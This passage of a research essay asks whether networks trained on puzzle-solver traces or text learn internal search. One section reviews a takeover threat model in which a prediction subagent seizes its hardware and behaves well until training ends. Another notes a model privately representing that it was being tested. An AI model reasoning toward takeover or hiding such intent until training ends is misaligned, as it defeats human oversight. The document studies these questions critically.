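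On most moves, a network that predicts the solver and a network that aims to solve the puzzle would write the same digit. They come apart when the solver guesses. Suppose a cell could be 3 or 7, only 7 leads to a solution, and the solver tries the two digits in random order. A network that aimed to solve the puzzle, and could see where each guess led, would write 7. The best prediction is to give each digit a probability of one half. If p is the probability the network gives to 7, its average loss on this token is

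−½ log p − ½ log (1 − p)

which is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 1.20 at p = 0.9. Training on these traces therefore penalizes a network for guessing better than its solver.

This suggests a test that needs no new training. Researchers could collect positions where the solver guesses and compare the probabilities the network gives to right and wrong digits. A strong preference for the right digits would be hard to explain as prediction of the solver's moves. Equal probabilities would be less informative, because the network might be unable to compute which digit is right, or might compute it without this affecting the probabilities.

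Giannoulis and colleagues trained their one-guess network with a loss that rewarded guesses that unlock the grid. Their result shows that a small change to the loss can make a network's guesses look much more purposeful, but it does not establish whether the network represents that purpose.

### Training on a flawed solver

A solver with a systematic mistake would distinguish more clearly between predicting a solver's output and solving the formula. Suppose a SAT solver backtracks correctly on every variable except a. If it guesses that a is true and this fails, it declares the formula unsatisfiable without trying a as false. On the four-clause formula from the first section, it would assume a, deduce b, reach the contradiction and write "unsatisfiable". This is wrong because the formula holds when a is false and c and d are true.

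Researchers would train a network on this solver's traces and then give it new formulas that trigger the bug. The network would have seen correct backtracking on all the other variables, so it could have learned the right step. It could either copy the solver's wrong verdict or set a to false.

Training pushes the network towards copying the solver's mistake. If the network gave the wrong verdict a probability of only 1%, its loss on that token would be 4.6 each time the bug appeared in the training text. We should therefore expect it to copy the mistake, and if it did, this would show that the aim of solving the formula doesn't control its output at that point. The result would not rule out a goal of predicting accurately. It would not rule out internal search either, because the network might find the right assignment and still write "unsatisfiable" because the solver would.

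A network that corrected the bug would be more surprising, but the correction could have a mundane explanation. The shortest rule for backtracking treats all variables alike, so a network might learn that rule and miss the exception. If so, training on more examples of the bug should make the corrections disappear.

Researchers could get a clearer result by training one network on traces from both a correct and a flawed solver, with a label at the start of each trace to identify the solver. The network would then have learned to continue a trace as either solver would.

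| Result | Most likely explanation | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| It copies the mistake | It predicts the solver | Whether it also found the right answer internally |
| It corrects the mistake, but less often after more flawed examples | It learned a general rule before it learned the exception | Whether the rule involves any internal search |
| It has learned what the labels mean, but corrects the mistake even under the flawed solver's label | Something other than prediction favours correct solutions | Whether this extends to other kinds of puzzle |

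No one seems to have published this experiment on a puzzle solver. Valmeekam and colleagues came close with maze networks trained on shuffled traces, which learned to write irrelevant traces along with correct paths. Further training with rewards for correct paths raised accuracy on loop-free mazes from 83.3% to 99.5%, but none of the correct paths came with a valid trace. Both the traces and the paths stayed close to what the networks were trained to produce, with no sign of a general drive towards correct search.

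The mistakes are more systematic in an experiment on school mathematics. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained a one-billion-parameter language model on worked solutions. In each of 360 versions of the data, they inserted one kind of mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing, or gave the wrong final answer after correct working. Accuracy was 43.61% after training on correct solutions. When every solution was corrupted, it averaged 13.80% and in the worst case fell almost to zero. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, then raised the models' accuracy to about 60%, roughly the same as when it followed training on correct solutions.

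This fits the view that imitation passes on a teacher's mistakes and that rewarding correct answers removes them. But it is an imperfect version of the flawed-solver test, because the model had already learned some arithmetic from ordinary text, and a drop in accuracy could come from either confusion or faithful copying.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) points out that training rewards a model for fitting systematic errors in its supervision, and that a strong model learning from a weaker one avoids some of the teacher's errors but not all. A network trained on the flawed solver might likewise reproduce the bug only some of the time, in which case how often it does so would matter more than any single answer.

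### Giving the search another target

If a search routine takes its objective as an input, changing that input should redirect the search. Wentworth's definition of general-purpose search depends on this property, and some alignment researchers hope to use it for safety. They would find the search inside a trained network, locate where it reads its objective, and substitute a different one. But the search may rely on heuristics suited to its old objective. For example, a chess program's table of won endgames would be little help if the new objective were to keep as many pawns as possible.

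Changing the puzzle is the weakest form of retargeting. Valmeekam and colleagues' maze networks take the goal cell as part of their input, so a different goal requires a different path. Any method that solves mazes, including one made of heuristics, would also change its path.

A stronger test is to edit the activations while keeping the input fixed. Researchers could run the network on the four-clause formula and on a second version in which (a or c) becomes (a or not-c). Since a has to be false, the original forces c to be true and the second version forces it to be false. They could then patch the activations for the changed clause from the second run into the first. If the network now made c false, it would be reading its conditions from those activations.

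Unit propagation without any search could also pass this test. The result would be stronger evidence if the same patch also changed which guesses the network abandoned and which verdict it gave, because that would suggest that one stored set of conditions guides the whole procedure. If some steps followed the new clause and others the old one, the network would have no single objective to change.

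Retargeting is harder on Sudoku, where the input doesn't state the rules. Kniazev and Fijalkow's patches changed which digits appeared to be on the board, not the rules. One could also patch the map so that every box always looks empty, then give the network grids that follow only the row and column rules. If the network solved them, the box rule would be a removable part of its procedure.

Apparently no one has published either experiment on a network trained on solver traces. The edits to Sokoban networks described earlier changed a planned route but not its target.

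### A subagent that directs attention

A network could also contain a goal-directed part without the whole network having a goal. Hubinger and colleagues make a different claim, and they warn against reading "mesa-optimizer" as a "subagent" inside the network.

Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists four requirements for reasoning from consequences: a system has to predict the outcomes of actions, rank those outcomes, search for actions with high-ranking outcomes, and output those actions. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter use the last requirement to dispute the argument that a network able to simulate human planning must contain a dangerous planner. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. It might work out which emails would get computers manufactured, but no computers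 will be made unless something sends the emails. A predictor uses the plan only as information about what a person is likely to write next.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, hosts the paper. Michael K. Cohen is at the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcus Hutter is at Google DeepMind. The paper was public by April 2024, when Vasco Grilo posted a link to it on a forum. Google DeepMind's publication page lists it under *AI Magazine* with the date 21 November 2025.

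The objection about unsent emails would not apply to a subagent that directs a network's attention, because its choices take effect inside the network. The idea goes back to *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which argued that even an AI system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a forum post from 2022, develops this for predictors, which must decide which inputs to use, which computations to prioritize and when to stop. Training makes these decisions serve accurate prediction. The post argues that if the predictor later became able to take over its own hardware, the natural generalization would be to use that ability for prediction too.

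Cohen and Hutter set out the argument for a network that imitates people:

1. Imitation means predicting what a person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are easiest to achieve after gaining control over humanity.
5. The part that directs attention will realize this and act on it.

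Cohen and Hutter reject the last two steps. Predicting the next action is a short-term goal, so a takeover would have little time to help achieve it. Their main objection concerns how the subagent would model the consequences of its actions, which it must do to choose between them. In the simpler model, its actions affect only the computation that produces the prediction. In the more complex one, they also affect the outside world through the computer that runs the computation. Both models fit everything the subagent has observed, because computers are built so that a calculation has no noticeable effect on the world before it finishes. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the subagent would adopt the simpler model and see no way to seize control.

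Cohen and Hutter argue that the complex model must add a link between the world and the choices the subagent doesn't make, because the subagent has to work out what would follow from those choices in order to plan. The model might seem to need almost nothing extra, since a good predictor of people already knows about Earth and its computers, but they answer that this knowledge covers only the choices the subagent actually makes.

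In the comments on the 2022 post, a critic raised a different objection. A subagent that gave up some accuracy now for more control later would increase the loss, so training would weaken it. The author replied that a capable subagent would behave well until training was over. The critic answered that training would first have to pass through clumsier versions, which would sometimes misjudge when they were in training and reveal themselves.

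The weakest part of the attention-director argument is the step from decisions to a goal. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network has heads that direct attention to particular columns or boxes, which helps the network predict. They don't fully explain how the heads select what to read, but nothing they found suggests that a head predicts what would happen if it read something else. Training could have fixed useful attention patterns in advance, just as a designer fixes the shape of a bottle cap.

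The rebuttal depends most on its premise about simplicity. Cohen and Hutter treat it as common knowledge that a subagent would disregard the more complex model, and they don't defend the claim in detail. Nobody has measured how much more complex that model would be for a network that already represents people and computers. It is also uncertain how strongly training favours short descriptions, as the dispute over compression showed.

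Their argument also covers only pure imitation. Under reinforcement learning, a network's output can affect its next input and its reward, so a model that stops at the end of one computation fits the network's experience less well. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes all leading language models as reinforcement-learning agents kept close to a purely predictive base.

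Researchers can use puzzle-solving networks to test only the early steps of the attention-director argument. Sudoku traces contain nothing about computers or people, so a network trained on them has no model of the outside world in which its choices could matter. But researchers could still check whether any part of the network compares ways of directing attention by how well each would help predict the next token.

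## What small puzzles can show about large language models

Language models differ from Sudoku networks in training and size, as well as in what they know about people and computers. Their training text has no fixed rules, covers many kinds of task, and mostly leaves out the reasoning behind its claims. The models are also far larger, and developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning. Some of these differences make general search more likely in a language model than in a puzzle solver, and others make it less likely.

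### What puzzles make easier to check

Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out Texas first, or it might have memorized a similar sentence. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found evidence of both. When they replaced the activity that represented Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the answer. The model also used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

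Researchers can settle such questions more cleanly with a puzzle network. They generate all the training examples, so they can leave out a pattern on purpose and test whether the network still works without it. They also know a correct algorithm and can check every line of a written trace against it, as Pan and colleagues did with DPLL. A short program can grade the final answer, which is harder for a poem because many different second lines would be good. A network with 42 million parameters also takes little compute to retrain with one thing changed.

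This makes puzzles good for testing sweeping claims. A single predictive network that searches internally refutes the claim that prediction never produces search, and the small 2-SAT network that checks all assignments in parallel is arguably an example. Likewise, a network that solves puzzles without searching refutes the claim that accurate prediction always requires search. These examples don't show how common internal search is in language models, which depends on how their training differs from that of the puzzle networks.

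### Which way the differences push

Sudoku's rules never change, so a network can encode them in its weights. Kniazev and Fijalkow's network did this with attention heads for particular rows, columns and boxes. A language model must handle constraints that vary between documents, such as the metre of a poem or the data types in a computer program. A routine that takes its constraints from the text would be more useful for this, so language models probably use more general search than Sudoku networks suggest.

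Puzzles, however, also state everything needed to test a solution. A search has to score its options, and in SAT the score is exact. But nobody can compute from the first half of a letter whether a proposed second half is what the writer wrote. Search has less advantage over a good first guess when its scores are unreliable.

Solver traces show the steps of a search algorithm, whereas ordinary text often omits the reasoning behind its conclusions. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, analysed 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and checking were infrequent even there. We should therefore expect a network to learn written search more easily from traces than from web pages. But a network trained on traces can write down steps that a language model has to carry out internally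 when a text gives only the conclusion. If the trace-trained network lacks internal search, that is only weak evidence that language models lack it too.

A network trained on a single task also gains nothing from a routine that could be shared across tasks. Suppose a general search routine takes up as much of a network's capacity as ten specialized methods. If the network only has to solve one type of puzzle, a specialized method takes a tenth of the capacity. But if it has to solve fifty types of problem, the general routine takes only a fifth of the capacity that fifty specialized methods would, as long as it works on all of them. This is probably the best reason to think that results from puzzle networks underestimate how general a large model's methods are.

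Large models share components between tasks. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature (a pattern of activity with a recognizable meaning) in Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. It was active in ordinary sums, in a table of astronomical measurements and in academic citations. One citation was to volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which implied a publication year of 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998.

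But the shared component is a lookup rule for the last digit. The model combines it with a separate, rough estimate of the sum, which is consistent with the bundles of arithmetic heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in other language models. When prompted to explain how it had added 36 and 59, the model instead produced a description of the school method of carrying the 1. Training on many tasks evidently led the model to reuse a heuristic widely, which is not the same as learning to search.

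Greater size could make a model either more general or more reliant on special cases. More layers loosen the limit on serial steps that Vendrov's argument relies on, but more parameters leave more room for special cases. Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more. However, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same features for a text and its translations more often than a smaller model did, a sign of more general representations.

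Because chatbots are trained with both prediction and reinforcement learning, researchers who found a search routine in one couldn't easily tell which kind of training had produced it. A network trained only to predict solver traces avoids this problem, so it is better evidence about predictive training, though worse evidence about the systems people use.

### Planning ahead within one pass

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Internal search might explain the improvement, but so might longer chains of simple deductions or better heuristics.

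In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described the Jacobian lens, a tool for reading some of these unwritten steps, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each token in a model's vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the activations that, on average over many texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. Researchers can use these directions to see which words are active inside the model and to swap one word for another.

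They used the lens on a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "night". Before the model began the second line, "fight" was active, and the line ended in "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the model wrote "morning light". "Morning" comes before the rhyme, so the planned word had influenced the words leading up to it.

The lens also showed chains of dependent steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the top reading was 21, then 42, then 49 at successively deeper layers. Another test used 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such as how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Swapping the unstated "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 54% of trials on the smallest of three Claude models and 70% on the other two.

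A search needs chains like these, but it also has to compare options, and a chain with one option at each step doesn't do that. The 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues has better evidence that a model can represent alternatives. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to "grab it". At the line break, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model then compared the man's hunger to a starving rabbit's, but when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a line ending in "habit".

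They also injected features for words that the model had not chosen, "rabbit" and "green", into 25 other poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The new line usually made sense, such as one about a green meadow where the original had described a peaceful night. In a test on the carrot poem, the same kind of edit worked only at the line break, which suggests that the model chooses a rhyme there.

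This comes close to the retargeting test that no one has run on a puzzle network. The input stays the same, an edit to the activations changes the target, and the model finds a different way to reach the new target. However, the range of targets is narrow, since each is a word at the end of a line.

It is also unclear whether the model compares the lines its options would lead to. It could score "rabbit" and "habit" for rhyme and subject, then build a line only for the word with the higher score. To show that the model searches in Vendrov's sense, researchers would need to find that it works out something about the line each word would require and uses this to choose between them.

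Some of this planning could come from prediction alone. In a forum discussion of *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, one of the researchers explained why with a smaller example. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, the model answers "An astronomer". It can predict "An" rather than "A" only if it has already worked out that the next word starts with a vowel.

A writer often knows how a sentence will end, so the early words hint at the later ones, and a network can lower its loss by anticipating the ending. A network can't lower its loss this way on Kniazev and Fijalkow's traces, because their solver picks its guesses without looking ahead. Results from networks trained on such traces may therefore understate how much ordinary text encourages a network to look ahead.

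### Backtracking before and after rewards

Many language models also search in their written reasoning. Gandhi and colleagues tested how much this depends on what a model learned before reinforcement learning. They used Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, which each have about three billion parameters. Both were base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

The task was CountDown, the number game that Qin and colleagues also used. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32 could answer (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Qwen and Llama started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of problems and Llama about 30%.

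Before this training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing attempts much more often than Llama did. Even a 70-billion-parameter Llama model rarely backtracked. To test whether these habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues first trained the small Llama on worked examples that contained them. Reinforcement learning then raised its score to Qwen's level or above.

Examples with wrong answers worked as well as examples with right ones, as long as they showed the same habits. Correct traces were also not necessary for good results in Valmeekam and colleagues' maze experiments. Filler text of the same length didn't help, and Llama stayed at 30–35%, so extra tokens alone are not enough, at least on this task.

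The last experiment is the most relevant to predictive training. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical documents that contained backtracking, checking and similar habits, and had a language model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers. They then continued Llama's predictive training on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning, this Llama matched Qwen. A control version, trained on the same amount of text with few of these habits, improved much less.

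A model can learn to backtrack by predicting text that contains backtracking, and rewards then make it backtrack more often. Gandhi and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that already appears in some successful attempts. Solver traces contain far more backtracking than ordinary web pages, so a Sudoku network's skill at written search is a poor guide to what a model would learn from those pages.

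These experiments concern written search, with one possible exception. Early in its reinforcement learning, Qwen wrote comments on its attempts, such as "too high". Later it dropped the comments and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It may now be checking each result against the target internally. If so, a small part of the search has moved from the text into the network, though a single forward pass can easily compare two numbers.

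### What researchers can see inside large models

If researchers don't find a search routine in a language model, their tools may have missed it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the other half or their method had missed the plans. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

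The Jacobian lens has different gaps. It covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the part of the activations it describes accounts for at most 10% of their variance. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, an outside reviewer writing at Anthropic's request distinguishes the space the lens measures from the space in which the model thinks. The hope is that the first approximates the second. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning.

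A list of active words is still a poor way to detect search. In the SAT example from the first section, the step that reveals search is "b would have to be true if a were". If a lens showed "b" and "true", researchers could not tell whether the network had deduced that b is true or was only trying out a. The rhyme experiments have the same problem, since finding two active words doesn't show that the network compared them.

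Full sentences could express such a step. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward faithful explanation, so a plausible sentence about an abandoned option would need to be confirmed by other methods, such as patching.

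Two of the main research teams have scaled back their aim of explaining models completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that they have moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they can measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that can help safety work within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly reason without writing it down, so their written reasoning may become less useful for catching problems.

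Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire is more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, where they found that neurons in language models are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely.

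If they are right, researchers could study a language model's neurons the way Kniazev and Fijalkow studied the naked-single detectors in their Sudoku network. But describing those detectors did not show whether the network had learned one rule or 81, and the retraining that could show this is much harder with a large language model.

### How far a puzzle result should move the odds

"Clarifying mesa optimization" argues that findings about search in toy models will be hard to transfer to large models, where optimization will probably be messier and more varied. It suggests that studying how toy networks play chess to understand how a future model might plan a takeover could be like studying how babies plan hand movements to understand how adults plan to take over the world.

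One reader agreed that insights would not transfer directly but thought researchers should start with simple cases anyway. The sceptic conceded that toy models are better than nothing, and said that if a small network turned out to run a textbook algorithm for the knapsack problem, that would be a substantial reason to reconsider. So a puzzle result can matter even on the sceptical view if it is surprising enough.

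A rough calculation shows how much. All the figures in it are illustrative. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a trace-trained puzzle network contains a reusable search procedure, and also a 20% chance that a large predictive model does. Odds of 20% to 80% are 1 to 4. New evidence multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

P(result if the network has a reusable search) / P(result if it has only heuristics)

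High accuracy on familiar puzzles is about equally likely whether a network has learned a reusable search or heuristics. If the probability is 0.95 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Success on puzzles with new rules is stronger evidence of a reusable search. If its probability is 0.6 for a network with a reusable search and 0.1 for one with heuristics, the ratio is 6. Odds of 1:4 that the network has a reusable search (a probability of 20%) would then rise to 6:4 (60%).

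That 60% applies to the puzzle network. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the result carries over, meaning that the large model has a reusable search if and only if the puzzle network does. Otherwise the puzzle result is irrelevant and the estimate for the large model stays at 20%. The new estimate is then

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%

The odds for the large model increase by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 6. If the puzzle network fails on new rules, the likelihood ratio is 0.4 / 0.9, and the estimate for the puzzle network drops to 10%. The table gives the estimate for the large model in both cases.

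| Chance that the result carries over | After success on new rules | After failure on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 19% |
| 30% | 32% | 17% |
| 80% | 52% | 12% |

Failure changes the estimate less because it was the expected result. There is also a limit to what repeated success can do. Even if further experiments made it certain that puzzle networks contain a reusable search, the estimate for the large model could only reach

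0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 20% = 44%

as long as the chance of carrying over stayed at 30%. Beyond that point, another successful puzzle experiment is worth less than evidence about whether puzzle results apply to large models.

Researchers could get such evidence by removing the differences one at a time. They could start with a puzzle network whose mechanism they understand and retrain it on several kinds of puzzle, then on traces with missing steps, and then on a mixture of puzzles and ordinary text. They could also make the network larger, or add reinforcement learning at the end. If the same mechanism remained after all these changes, 30% would be too low. If it broke up into separate heuristics as soon as the training data included ordinary text, the scepticism in "Clarifying mesa optimization" would be justified.
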